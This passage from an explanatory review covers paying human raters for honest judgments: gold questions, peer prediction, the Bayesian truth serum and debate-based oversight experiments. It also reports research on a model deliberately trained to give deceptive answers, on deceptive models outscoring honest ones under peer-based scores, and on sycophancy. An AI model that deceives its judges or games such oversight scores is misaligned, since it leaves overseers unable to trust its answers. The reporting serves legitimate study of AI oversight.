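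Their alternative is to show raters some pairs twice. A rater with commitment η gives the same answer both times with probability 1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2, where δ/2 is the chance that a careful rater changes their answer. If that chance is 5%, careful raters repeat their answer 95% of the time, while raters who toss a coin repeat theirs 50% of the time. These rates don't depend on how divided the public is.

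That advantage depends on careless raters choosing at random. A rater who always picks the longer response is consistent but puts in almost no effort. Swapping the order of the responses would catch someone who always picks the first one, but not someone who goes by length. Inconsistent answers to repeated pairs are a useful warning sign, but a large bonus for consistency would reward these shortcuts.

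### All-or-nothing bonuses and pay per item

Once the company has a check, it must decide how the results determine pay. Liu, Wang and colleagues use a principal-agent model, the standard economic description of hiring someone whose effort you can't see. The company announces the pay rule, then the rater chooses η by weighing expected pay against effort. They compare the company's result with what it could achieve by observing η directly, and ask how fast the shortfall shrinks as the number of checked items, *n*, grows.

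- With an all-or-nothing bonus for passing a test, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√(*n* log *n*).
- With pay that rises steadily with the share of items passed, it shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*, and no other contract can improve on that rate.

Increasing the number of checks from 25 to 100 cuts the shortfall to about 42% of its former size under the all-or-nothing bonus and to 25% under steady pay. These rates don't show which scheme has the smaller shortfall for a given number of checks.

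The all-or-nothing bonus improves slowly as gold questions are added because raters adjust their effort to the test. If a rater's accuracy stayed fixed above the pass mark, the chance of failing would shrink exponentially with the number of gold questions. But a more precise test lets a rater work closer to the pass mark without much risk. Suppose the pass mark is 80%. With 20 gold questions, letting accuracy slip from 95% to 90% lowers the chance of a bonus from 99.7% to 95.7%. With 100, the chance drops only from almost 100% to 99.9%, so the rater has even less reason to stay at 95%. The company can raise the pass mark, but then good raters again sometimes fail through bad luck, and risk-averse raters need higher pay to accept that.

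Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, extend the slower rate to a broad class of statistical tests. They also note that the pass mark in an all-or-nothing bonus gives the company clearer control over the quality of work that raters choose. If raters care only about average pay, the comparison doesn't matter, because steady pay achieves the ideal result with a single check.

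### Gold questions for preference data

Liu, Cai and colleagues draw two criteria for gold questions from their model:

1. The answer should be certain. If careful people split evenly, a wrong answer says nothing about effort.
2. The question should look like the others and come from the same kind of material, so that raters treat it in the same way.

To find gold questions, they run a reward model over the unlabelled pairs and select those where its predicted preference is furthest from 50%. Experts can then remove unsuitable pairs. On most of the six preference datasets they tested, the model matched the recorded preference on more than 90% of the pairs when they looked only at the 10% where it was most confident. They recommend using a few tens to a hundred gold questions, because raters can learn to recognise a small set.

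The criteria conflict because the most certain pairs are also the easiest. A rater who works carefully only until the choice looks obvious would get all of these pairs right and still guess on the close calls. Selecting pairs with a reward model also pays raters for agreeing with that model, even where it is confidently wrong. Expert review is therefore needed, and some gold questions should be pairs that look close but that experts can settle with work, such as two pieces of code of which only one runs.

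Liu, Cai and colleagues tested their selection method on 90 people recruited through Prolific. Each person judged which response was safer in nine pairs, including two gold questions, and earned a bonus worth half the base pay for getting both gold questions right. For 45 people, the gold questions were ordinary pairs that the reward model had selected. The other 45 saw the same two pairs with an added note on which response to select, a common attention check in surveys.

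| Type of gold question | Accuracy on the other seven pairs, passed both | Accuracy, failed at least one | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Pairs with an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

The ordinary pairs separated good raters from poor ones slightly better, but with so few people and only seven pairs each, a 4-point difference between the gaps could easily be chance. One instructed question required raters to select the response that helped a user hurt an ex-partner, although the task was to choose the safer one, so raters who failed it may have been following the main instructions. Because everyone could earn the same bonus, the experiment tests how well gold questions identify careful raters, not whether the bonus makes raters more careful.

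### A large bonus with little effect

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) compared raters with and without a bonus. The Google DeepMind team recruited people through Prolific to check whether sentences written by the AI model Gemini were factually accurate. The comparison used 280 difficult sentences on which an AI fact-checker had low confidence. Raters in the bonus groups could double their hourly pay by completing at least six ratings with at least 80% accuracy.

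Raters with no AI assistance had an accuracy of 67.3% without the bonus and 68.9% with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.30). Raters who saw search results and evidence collected by the AI scored 73.3% without the bonus and 72.4% with it. The bonus also didn't significantly improve accuracy for raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts as well as the evidence. Raters took longer when offered the bonus, so they probably tried harder.

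The one exception was sentences that the AI fact-checker had judged wrongly, on which unassisted raters improved from 61.4% to 67.1%. Those sentences were harder for people too, so extra effort may have mattered more there. But the result is barely significant (*p* = 0.049), and Jain and colleagues ran many comparisons.

The design of the bonus may explain part of the weak effect. A rater who is right 67% of the time has about a 6% chance of reaching 80% accuracy over 36 ratings, which was roughly the average number per person in the main experiments. Improving to 70% raises that chance to only 11%. Stopping after six ratings would give the same 67% rater a 36% chance, so raters also had an incentive to do less work. Their actual chances were probably better because they also judged some easier sentences, but a pass mark far above most people's accuracy gives them little reason to make small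 improvements. Paying for each correct rating would have rewarded any improvement.

Practice was associated with a larger gain than the bonus was. In a later round, unassisted raters from the same pool, who by then had more fact-checking experience, scored 74.1% on the same 280 sentences. The comparison wasn't randomised, and the raters who kept returning may have been better to begin with.

### When money can help

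A bonus can improve a rating only if further work would change the rater's belief. If a rater can't follow a proof, an hour of reading leaves them at 50%, and their expected payment stays the same under any proper rule. When reading helps only slightly, the bonus must be much larger to justify the time. If 30 seconds of reading moves a rater from 50% to 55% instead of 80%, covering the same 6.7 cents of time requires a maximum bonus per question of at least $1.33 under the flat bonus and about $27 under the quadratic rule. Bonuses that large also make it more tempting to hand the work to a language model.

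Payment is more likely to help when raters could find the answer but don't bother. This fits Burdea and Woon's finding that a bonus led fewer people to answer exactly 50%. Payment may well also reduce errors made in haste, such as missing the word "not" in a sentence.

A requester can test whether raters lack effort or knowledge by offering a bonus to a random half of them on a batch of gold questions, then comparing the two groups' time and accuracy. If both are higher with the bonus, it is producing useful effort, and the requester can judge whether the gain is worth the price. If raters take longer but aren't more accurate, they probably lack knowledge, and the money would be better spent on training, source material or specialists. If neither changes, the bonus may be too small, too hard to reach or badly explained, and it makes sense to fix those problems before concluding that payment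 doesn't work.

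## Paying when no answer key exists

The payment rules described so far all require true answers to at least some questions, but for many questions about AI systems the true answer will never be known. Nobody can look up whether a model's research plan is sound, or whether its summary of a long legal file left out something important. Experts who could answer such questions may cost too much or disagree among themselves. If they can settle even a few dozen items, using those as gold questions is simpler than any method in this section. Otherwise the requester can only compare raters' reports with one another. Comparing reports can also work for matters of taste, as long as raters have a real preference to report.

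### Why paying for agreement fails

Without an answer key, the obvious alternative is to pay raters a bonus for matching another rater's answer. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) shows the problem with this through an example about product reviews, whose numbers also work for AI answers. Suppose half of a model's answers are good and half are poor. A careful rater finds nothing wrong with 85% of the good ones and 45% of the poor ones, so 65% of all answers look fine.

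A rater who finds a fault can infer that the answer is probably poor. But the next rater still has a 54% chance of finding nothing wrong, so a rater who wants to match the next rater should report "fine". If everyone reasons this way, every rater reports "fine" and the requester learns nothing. Raters who expect this can match each other without reading the answers.

### Peer prediction

Miller and colleagues still compare each rater with a randomly chosen peer, but they don't pay for a match. Their method, peer prediction, works as follows:

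1. The rater reports "fine" or "fault".
2. The requester uses that report to forecast what the peer will say. The chance of "fine" is 71% if the rater said "fine" and 54% if the rater said "fault".
3. The requester scores the forecast against the peer's actual report with a strictly proper scoring rule, and pays the rater that score.

The table compares a $1 bonus for matching with peer prediction under the quadratic rule, assuming that the peer is honest.

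| What the rater found | Matching: says "fine" | Matching: says "fault" | Peer prediction: says "fine" | Peer prediction: says "fault" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing wrong | **71¢** | 29¢ | **79¢** | 76¢ |
| A fault | **54¢** | 46¢ | 72¢ | **75¢** |

Under peer prediction, honesty pays best in both rows, though only by about 3 cents. Raters don't have to calculate anything, but the requester has to know how many answers are good and how often careful raters find faults in good and bad answers. Raters must also believe those figures, and their errors must be independent given the answer's quality.

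Honesty is also only one of several equilibria, meaning patterns of behaviour in which no rater can gain by being the only one to change. If everyone says "fine" without reading, each rater earns 92 cents, compared with an average of 78 cents when everyone is honest. A rater who reports a fault while the others say "fine" earns only 78 cents. *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum* (Liu and Chen, 2018) cites a 2014 experiment by Gao and colleagues in which people reached untruthful equilibria more often than the truthful one.

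Peer prediction can also penalise a rater who notices what others miss, and in AI oversight that rater's report is often the most important. Suppose an expert finds a subtle fault and expects 95% of raters to overlook it. The expert expects to earn 78 cents for reporting the fault and 90 cents for saying "fine".

These calculations also don't account for risk, because they concern only average pay. Zhang, Pennock and Xu (2025), in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, set a stronger standard, under which honesty must give a rater at least as good a chance of reaching any given score as any other strategy would. They find that no existing method meets this standard without strong assumptions, and they propose one that does for questions with two answers. Where scores have upper and lower limits, requesters could also convert them into chances of winning a fixed prize, as in the binarized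 scoring rule.

Yu (2026), in *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement*, proves a similar guarantee for rankings, such as a rater's ordering of several AI responses. The payment depends on how many pairs the rater and a random peer put in the same order. The proof covers standard models in which each ranking is a noisy version of a common one, so the guarantee may not hold where raters' tastes differ systematically.

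### The Bayesian truth serum

In 2004 Dražen Prelec published the Bayesian truth serum, a method that doesn't require the requester to know any probabilities in advance. Each rater gives an answer and predicts what share of raters will give each answer. The method rewards answers that turn out to be more common than raters predicted.

Let *f*ₖ be the share of raters who gave answer *k*, *g*ₖ the geometric mean of everyone's predictions for that share, and *y*ₖ the rater's own prediction. In the form that Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, set out, a rater who gives answer *j* scores

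ln(*f*ⱼ/*g*ⱼ) + α Σ *f*ₖ ln(*y*ₖ/*f*ₖ).

The part before the plus sign is the information score, which is positive when answer *j* is "surprisingly common". The rest is the prediction score, which is zero for a perfect prediction and negative otherwise. The requester chooses the prediction score's weight, α.

Suppose 100 raters check a proof, and 40 of them find an error. Those 40 predict that 40% of raters will find one, while the other 60 predict 20%. The geometric mean of the predictions is 26% for "error" and 71% for "no error". With α = 1, the scores are:

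| Answer | Actual share | Information score | Prediction score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Error" | 40% | 0.42 | 0 | 0.42 |
| "No error" | 60% | −0.17 | −0.10 | −0.28 |

The minority answer scores higher because it was more common than people expected. A rater who found nothing would have scored better by claiming to have found an error, but had no reason to expect that. This rater expects only 20% of raters to report an error. Those 20% will predict a higher share, which raises the geometric mean of the predictions to about 23%. Claiming an error would then score about −0.14, while "no error" would score about 0.06.

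The method relies on the false consensus effect described earlier. In moderation, this effect is rational because a rater's own answer is evidence about what others will say. Raters also need to start from the same prior beliefs, and the proof that honesty is an equilibrium requires a large group. The required size depends on those prior beliefs, which the requester doesn't know.

A minority of experts can score well under this method. If 5% of raters find a subtle fault and most of the others predicted 1%, "fault" is more common than predicted and scores highly. Raters also have less incentive to coordinate than under peer prediction. With α = 1 the scores add up to zero, so a group that agrees on one answer gains nothing in total. However, raters who all report the opposite of what they believe, and predict accordingly, earn the same as an honest group.

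The best test with human participants is in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, which asked people which brand names and scientific terms they recognised. The researchers had secretly invented a third of the items. The scores heavily penalised claims to recognise invented items, and paying people by their scores made them more truthful. This is encouraging evidence about honesty, but recognising a name takes much less work than checking a proof.

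Prelec and two co-authors later used the same idea to combine answers instead of paying for them. MIT News reports that choosing the "surprisingly popular" answer produced 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting on questions that included general knowledge and medical diagnoses.

The payment is harder to explain than a scoring rule with an answer key, because raters can't work out a score until everyone has answered. The requester can truthfully promise only that honesty pays best when the other raters are honest too.

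### Subtracting chance agreement

Raters usually judge many items, which lets the requester measure how often two raters would agree by chance. Dasgupta and Ghosh used this in 2013 for yes-or-no questions, as Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, recount. The score for each item takes two steps:

1. Add a point if the rater and a peer gave the same answer to that item.
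2. Pick a different item that the peer judged, and subtract a point if the peer's answer there matches the rater's answer to the original item.

With Miller's numbers, two honest raters' answers match 62.5% of the time on the same item and 54.5% of the time on different items, so they earn the difference, an average of 0.08 points per item. If all raters always say "fine", their answers match every time in both comparisons and they score zero. Raters who answer by tossing a coin also average zero.

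Correlated agreement, a 2016 extension, handles questions with more than two answers. The requester counts two answers as agreement if raters give them to the same item more often than chance would predict. On a five-point scale, for example, a 4 from one rater and a 5 from another may count as agreement. The method assumes that the items are interchangeable and that each rater approaches them all in the same way.

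Because the signal in this example is weak, a rater would need to judge about 280 items before an honest rater's average score of 0.08 was two standard errors above zero. With fewer items, many guessers would outscore honest raters by luck.

Adding items doesn't help if raters all use the same shortcut. Suppose raters comparing two AI responses always pick the longer one, and response A is longer half the time. They agree on every shared item, but their answers to different items match only half the time, so they score 0.50 points per item, about six times as much as the honest raters above. The subtraction removes agreement that doesn't depend on the item, but it doesn't separate agreement based on quality from agreement based on length or a shared mistake.

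### Correcting a noisy reference answer

Sometimes the requester has a reference answer that is usually right, such as a junior reviewer's verdict. Scoring raters directly against it distorts their reports. Suppose the reference answer is "no" for 20% of the items whose true answer is "yes", and "yes" for 10% of those whose true answer is "no". A rater who believes with probability 80% that the true answer is "yes" expects the reference answer to be "yes" with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 66%. Under a proper scoring rule, this rater does best by reporting 66% instead of 80%.

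Liu and Chen's surrogate scoring rules remove the distortion. Let *S*(yes) and *S*(no) be what a proper rule would pay for the report under each true answer. Let *e*₁ be the reference's error rate when the truth is "yes" and *e*₀ its error rate when the truth is "no". The requester pays

- [(1 − *e*₀)*S*(yes) − *e*₁*S*(no)] / (1 − *e*₁ − *e*₀) if the reference says "yes";
- [(1 − *e*₁)*S*(no) − *e*₀*S*(yes)] / (1 − *e*₁ − *e*₀) if the reference says "no".

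Under the quadratic rule, a report of 80% should earn 96 cents if the truth is "yes" and 36 cents if it is "no". The corrected payments are $1.13 if the reference says "yes" and 27 cents if it says "no".

| True answer | Chance of $1.13 | Chance of 27¢ | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 80% | 20% | 96¢ |
| "No" | 10% | 90% | 36¢ |

On average, the rater earns exactly as much as they would with an answer key, so reporting 80% is optimal again, but each payment depends more on luck. With error rates of 40% for both answers, the same report would earn $2.16 or lose 84 cents, depending on the reference answer.

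When there is no separate reference, Liu and Chen use another rater's answer and estimate the error rates from patterns of agreement. Each item goes to three raters. The requester records how often one rater says "yes", how often two raters both do, and how often all three do. If 60% of the true answers are "yes" and raters have the error rates in the example, these figures are 52%, 38.8% and 30.8%. The only other explanation for the same figures is that 40% of the true answers are "yes" and raters usually report the opposite of the truth. A requester who knows which true answer is more common can rule this out.

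With enough raters and items, honesty is then each rater's best strategy whatever the others do, as long as every rater uses the same strategy on all items and the others' reports contain some information. If the others all say "yes" without reading, the estimated error rates add up to 1, so the requester can detect this and pay nothing.

The estimate also depends on raters making independent mistakes. If a persuasive but wrong AI argument fools all three raters, the method counts their agreement as accuracy. Liu and Chen computed scores for seven existing sets of human judgments. In one set, about art prices, the estimated error rates were 13% and 57%, close to the true 13% and 61%. In another, about skin lesions, the estimates were 13% and 29%, well below the true 29% and 43%. Shared misconceptions would cause an underestimate like this, although a small sample could too.

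Despite such errors, the surrogate scores were generally close to the scores computed from the true answers, including for more than 1,000 people forecasting over 100 geopolitical events. These forecasters weren't trying to earn surrogate scores, so the comparison shows that the scores can measure accuracy but doesn't show that they make people honest.

A requester who can afford some expert answers could use them to measure the reference's error rates. This avoids mistaking shared errors for accuracy, and the rule, corrected for those error rates, can then score answers to items that no expert has seen.

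### Raters who paste in a language model's answer

Language models give raters an easy way to agree without doing the work. Veselovsky and colleagues reported in 2023 that as many as 40% of Mechanical Turk workers used a model on a summarising task. Software that detects AI writing can't catch this when the answer is just a click on "A" or "B". Two raters who copy the same model's answers will agree on nearly every item, so correlated agreement can pay them more than raters who read the items themselves.

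Zhang, Pang and their co-authors adapt correlated agreement to this problem. The requester has a model answer the same questions, then groups the items by its answers. The score works as before, except that both items in each comparison must come from the same group. Among the items where the model chose A, raters who pasted its answers will almost always say "A", so they agree with each other about as often on different items as on the same one and score close to zero. Careful raters still agree more often on the same item than on different ones, because they notice things the model's answer doesn't capture.

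The strongest version of the guarantee holds only if the requester's copy of the model's answers explains all of the correlation between the answers that raters paste. In tests with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and three small open models, the copy didn't explain all of it, because separate answers from the same model were still correlated after accounting for that copy. The method therefore can't rule out a rater who reads each item and strategically blends their own view with the model's.

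A weaker condition is enough when raters either do the work or paste a model's answer. After sorting, human answers must have more in common with each other than pasted answers have with each other or with human answers. This condition generally held when the requester used the same model as the cheaters, but held less reliably when the models differed.

Zhang and colleagues tested how well scores detect cheaters. They took existing labels for 3,459 social media comments and 10,461 pairs of AI responses, and replaced some raters with simulated cheaters. Up to 20% copied GPT-4's answers, up to 20% answered at random and up to 20% mostly gave the most common answer. The table shows the chance that a randomly chosen original rater scored higher than a randomly chosen cheater, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

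| Task | Plain agreement | Correlated agreement | Adjusted for the model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful comments | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Offensive comments | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Toxic comments | 0.60 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Preferred AI response | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.85 |

The adjustment helped most on preferences, the data used to train reward models. It also made bad results much rarer there, raising the 10th percentile across the simulated crowds from 0.43 to 0.77. In most cases, the requester needed model answers for only half of the items to beat ordinary correlated agreement.

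These simulated cheaters never tried to evade the check, and the models they used are now several generations old. The score also rewards only what raters add to the model's answer, so an honest rater who agrees with the model on every item scores zero, just like one who pasted every answer. More good raters will score zero as models approach careful human judgment, so a low score is a reason to review the rater's work, not proof of cheating.

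### The same scores applied to models

Researchers have also used these scores on language models themselves, hiding the answer key during scoring and using it afterwards to check the results. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, score one model's answer by how much it helps a separate "expert" model predict another model's answer. The score is

ln P(other answer | this answer) − ln P(other answer).

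Researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model to give deceptive answers, then trained it again to prefer answers with high scores. The second round of training restored most of the lost accuracy, although the expert model had only 135 million parameters. Asking a 7-billion-parameter model to judge the answers directly worked less well.

Small experts were often better than large ones at separating honest models from deceptive ones. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a capable expert can already predict the other answer, so an honest hint adds little. A weak expert depends on the hint, so a misleading one hurts its prediction more.

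But the scores can also fail badly, and a requester without an answer key would not see it. With a 7-billion-parameter expert and four models answering, deceptive answers outscored honest ones once at least two of the four models were deceptive. The scores were more reliable with a smaller expert, though results were mixed when three of the four were deceptive. The scores' correlation with correctness was 0.19 with a half-billion-parameter expert and −0.16 with a 7-billion-parameter one, so wrong answers tended to score higher with the larger expert. The correlation between average scores and accuracy also varied by subject, from 0.80 in mathematics to 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

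Mytsyk and colleagues used the Bayesian truth serum to reduce sycophancy, a model's tendency to change its answer to suit the user. For each question, a 3-billion-parameter model produced 64 answers, each with a prediction of how common that answer would be, and training rewarded those with high scores. On 100 test questions, the share of answers that changed when the user stated an opinion fell from 23% to 4%, and accuracy in that condition rose from 80% to 93%. Training on labelled examples worked about as well and used roughly an eightieth of the computation.

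The effect didn't carry over reliably. Mytsyk and colleagues tried five models, and three hardly changed on the true-or-false questions. Two variants of the method with stronger guarantees for small groups did not significantly improve the results. When the reward left out the prediction score, the model eventually gave the same answer to everything. Rewarding only the prediction score worked nearly as well as the full method, even though that score doesn't depend on the answer, and the theory can't explain this result. The formal guarantees were a poor guide to which rewards worked, although each version was run only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

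Even when the training succeeds, it pushes a model toward its existing beliefs. If one of those beliefs is wrong, a user who is right will find it harder to correct the model.

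## Human judges in AI oversight experiments

When an AI system knows much more than the person supervising it, that person may be unable to check its answers and has to judge its arguments instead. Researchers study this situation with questions whose answers they know but the judge doesn't. The judge reads what one or two experts say, then reports how likely each answer is to be right. Because the researchers know the right answers, they can apply ordinary proper scoring rules to these reports.

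In a debate, two experts defend opposite answers and attack each other's arguments. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a way to supervise AI, assuming that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie. In a consultancy, the comparison condition, the judge questions a single expert. The expert argues for the right answer in about half of the sessions and for the wrong one in the rest, and the judge doesn't know which answer is being defended.

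### A score with a charge for time

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, designed the most instructive reward for such judges. The judges answered hard reading-comprehension questions about science-fiction stories, each with one right answer and one tempting wrong one. Experts who had read the story argued for answers to a judge who saw only their arguments and the short passages they quoted, which the software confirmed as genuine. Judges therefore started with almost no information, and in 91% of debates their first report gave each answer a probability between 45% and 55%.

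Nineteen people took turns as experts and judges. Twelve were undergraduates from New York University's debate team, who stood in for future AI systems when they argued, and six were members of the research team. In other sessions, the language model GPT-4 argued instead.

After each round, the judge reported a probability for each answer and chose whether to stop or hear more. The final score was

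log₂ *p* − 0.05*t*,

where *p* is the probability that the judge finally gave the right answer and *t* is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who reports 50% without hearing anything scores −1, and each halving of *p* costs one point, or one bit.

The first part is the logarithmic rule, which is strictly proper. The time penalty doesn't change that, because once the judge has decided to stop, *t* is the same whatever they report. Misreporting therefore lowers their expected score by as much as it would without the penalty.

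The charge matters when the judge decides whether to continue. An honest judge who gives one answer probability *p* expects a score of −*H*(*p*), where

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

This quantity, the entropy, measures the judge's remaining uncertainty in bits. Another round is worth hearing if the judge expects it to reduce that uncertainty by more than 0.05 bits.

Suppose a judge is 80% confident, where the entropy is 0.72 bits. They think the next round has a two-thirds chance of moving them to 90% (0.47 bits) and a one-third chance of moving them to 60% (0.97 bits). The average entropy afterwards would be 0.64 bits, so the round is worth about 0.09 bits and the judge should continue. If the next round could only move them to 85% or 75%, with equal chances, it would be worth 0.01 bits. The judge should then stop, unless they expect later rounds to be valuable enough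 to justify continuing.

Michael and colleagues chose a charge of 0.05 per round because a judge whose confidence rises from 90% to 92% gains slightly more than that (0.07 bits). But a judge at 90% can't expect their confidence to rise on average, because their present belief already averages over everything they might learn. A likely rise has to come with some chance of a fall. If the next round would move them to either 92% or 50%, the fall has about a 5% chance, and the round is worth only 0.04 bits, less than the charge. The charge therefore discourages more rounds than Michael and colleagues' reasoning suggests.

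As judges adjusted their probabilities, a bar graph showed the score they would receive if each answer turned out to be right. A leaderboard ranked judges by their average score, and the researchers asked them to make that average as high as possible. Pay was hourly and didn't depend on the score, so the judges' incentive was their rank. This kind of incentive can distort honest reports, as the next section describes. The bar graph also resembles the payoff display that Danz and colleagues found to push reports toward 50%. Every judge saw the graph, so the experiment can't show whether it had that effect.

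### Accuracy, overconfidence and stopping too early

| Setting | Sessions | Accuracy | Average rounds | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | 0.11 |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | 0.17 |
| AI debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | 0.16 |
| AI consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | 0.17 |

Calibration error is the average gap between judges' stated confidence and their accuracy, with reports grouped into 10-point bands. When the experts were human, judges were more accurate and better calibrated in debate than in consultancy. The difference in accuracy was only just significant (*p* = 0.04), and the comparison wasn't fully controlled because Michael and colleagues added the consultancy condition months into the project.

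With GPT-4 as the expert, debate had no advantage over a single consultant, partly because the model was bad at defending wrong answers. When it argued alone for the wrong answer, judges still chose the right one 87% of the time, compared with 60% when a human did so. Models have improved greatly since 2023, so these AI results are now mainly of historical interest.

Judges in every setting were overconfident when they reported 90% or more. In human debates, answers to which judges assigned a probability of at least 95% were right 88% of the time. Below 90%, judges tended to be underconfident in human debates and overconfident in human consultancies. These patterns are based partly on reports made during the sessions, which didn't affect the score.

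The logarithmic rule severely penalizes overconfidence near 100%. A judge who reports 99% on answers that are right 88% of the time scores −0.81 on average, while reporting 88% would score −0.53. The difference is larger than the penalty for five extra rounds. Judges still made this error, even though they learned the right answer after every session and regularly reviewed debates that had gone wrong as a group.

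Overconfidence also leads judges to stop too soon. A judge who is 97% confident expects to gain at most 0.19 bits by continuing, but if they are right only 88% of the time, they could gain up to 0.53. In a third of the debates that judges got wrong, they had stopped after a single round or immediately after switching sides, before the other expert could respond to the argument that had convinced them. Michael and colleagues suggest requiring another round in both cases, or rewarding correct answers more. They also suspect that the effort of judging another round discouraged judges from continuing, which the scoring didn't account for.

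### A slider with two bonus tables

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) had earlier paid judges money for their confidence reports in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*. They used questions from the same collection but gave judges up to five minutes with the story. All judges saw selected quotations. On some questions they also read an argument for each answer and then a counter-argument to each, all written by people. The 16 judges were freelancers who had done best in a pilot.

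Judges answered on a seven-point slider. The middle point meant abstaining, and each side had three steps of increasing confidence in one of the answers. The researchers used two bonus tables, one after the other. The table below shows each bonus in cents and the range of confidence over which it has the highest expected value.

| Slider position | First table: right / wrong | Best when confidence is | Second table: right / wrong | Best when confidence is |
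|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle (abstain) | 15 | below 57% | 20 | below 71% |
| One step | 30 / −5 | 57–62.5% | 35 / −17 | 71–76% |
| Two steps | 45 / −30 | 62.5–67% | 40 / −33 | 76–81% |
| Three steps | 60 / −60 | above 67% | 45 / −55 | above 81% |

Under the first table, a judge with confidence *p* expects to earn 35*p* − 5 cents from one step, 75*p* − 30 from two and 120*p* − 60 from three. One step beats the 15 cents for abstaining when *p* is above 20/35, or 57%, and comparing neighbouring steps in the same way gives the other limits. Parrish and colleagues give rounder numbers, saying that judges should abstain below 60% and use the strongest position from 70% under the first table, and abstain below 75% and use the strongest position from 85% under the second.

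These payments make the slider less informative than its seven positions suggest. Each intermediate step pays best on average over a range of only about five percentage points of confidence. Under the first table, a judge who is 68% sure should move the slider all the way, as should one who is 99% sure. The incentives are also tiny near the boundaries between steps. At 60% confidence, moving one step earns an average of one cent more than abstaining.

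Under the first table, judges reported more confidence than the researchers expected. In a survey after the pilot, several said they had avoided abstaining because they disliked looking indecisive or thought the task was to pick the answer that sounded more correct. The researchers then introduced the second table, told judges that abstaining was far better than a wrong answer, and promised not to disqualify anyone for abstaining often.

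| Judges' final reports | Abstained | Right | Wrong | Share right when they answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No arguments, first table | 7.7% | 74.8% | 17.5% | 81% |
| No arguments, second table | 19.6% | 66.7% | 13.7% | 83% |
| Arguments, first table | 7.1% | 72.2% | 20.7% | 78% |
| Arguments, second table | 22.0% | 64.7% | 13.3% | 83% |

The arguments didn't help under either payment table. When judges had read them, changing the table lowered the share of right answers by 7.5 points and of wrong answers by 7.4, so the extra abstentions seem to have replaced answers that were about as likely to be wrong as right. This was the aim of the new payments. Without arguments, about two-thirds of the answers that disappeared were right, so it is less clear that judges were better off abstaining.

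Abstentions clearly rose, but the improvement in accuracy among the remaining answers isn't statistically significant. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the new bonuses from that of the note and the promise. Judges who dislike looking indecisive may respond more to being told that abstaining is acceptable than to five extra cents.

### Confidence reports with no reward

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tried a proper score during training and then dropped it. They hired 30 judges through an annotation company at a flat $35 an hour and kept 21 for the main experiment. The setting was the same as in the Michael experiment, with stories that the judges couldn't read, except that GPT-4-Turbo did all the arguing.

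During training, judges saw the right answer after each question, along with an overall score based on the quadratic rule. Many concluded that they would score best by always reporting maximum confidence. They may have had little reason to think otherwise, because the training questions were easy. Under the quadratic rule, a judge who is 90% sure and reports 95% loses only 0.25% of the maximum score on average, but one who is 60% sure and reports 95% loses 12%. Judges would rarely have been that unsure during training.

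Khan and colleagues removed the score and told judges to give well-calibrated confidence. The judges also spent one to two paid hours on a calibration game from the forecasting site Metaculus. In the main experiment they received no feedback, and their pay did not depend on their reports. They divided 100% between the two answers in steps of 5 points, with a maximum of 95%, and could not choose 50%. They also explained each decision in writing.

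The judges made 953 judgments on 47 questions. They were right 88% of the time in debate and 78% in consultancy. Judges who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time. Brier scores were also better (lower) in debate than in consultancy. Khan and colleagues treat this as evidence of better calibration, but a Brier score also improves when judges get better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Accuracy was 10 points higher in debate, so that must explain some of the improvement.

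Debate judges were underconfident overall, unlike the judges in the Michael experiment who reported 90% or more. The calibration game may have made the debate judges more cautious. The form also capped reports at 95%, so even a judge who was certain and always right would count as underconfident.

Both accuracy and Brier scores varied less between judges in debate than in consultancy. Almost all of the extra variation in consultancy came from sessions in which the consultant defended the wrong answer, and some judges detected this much more often than others. The choice of judge therefore matters more when no opponent points out what the expert is hiding. Judges probably vary more than these results suggest, because the researchers had excluded the people who agreed least with the others or wrote poor explanations.

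### Experiments since 2025

In these designs, judges began with no strong opinion about the answer. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested judges who often had one, and asked for their confidence from 0% to 100% before and after each session. It reports that the average Brier score improved from 0.272 to 0.231 in debate but worsened from 0.266 to 0.335 in consultancy, with marked overconfidence at higher confidence levels.

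A judge who always reported 50% would score 0.25. People started out slightly worse than that, and a single adviser made them much worse. The refinement part of a Brier score, described in the first section, cannot exceed 0.25, so at least 0.085 of the final consultancy score must come from miscalibration. After debate, judges scored only a little better than 0.25.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment with 507 people recruited through Prolific. The topics were scientific and technical developments that few people know about, such as mirror life. About half the participants started with a false general belief about their topic. Each person chose between two specific statements, rated their confidence, read a debate or consultancy involving Claude Opus 4.5, then chose and rated again. Each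 person did this only once, so nobody could learn from earlier sessions.

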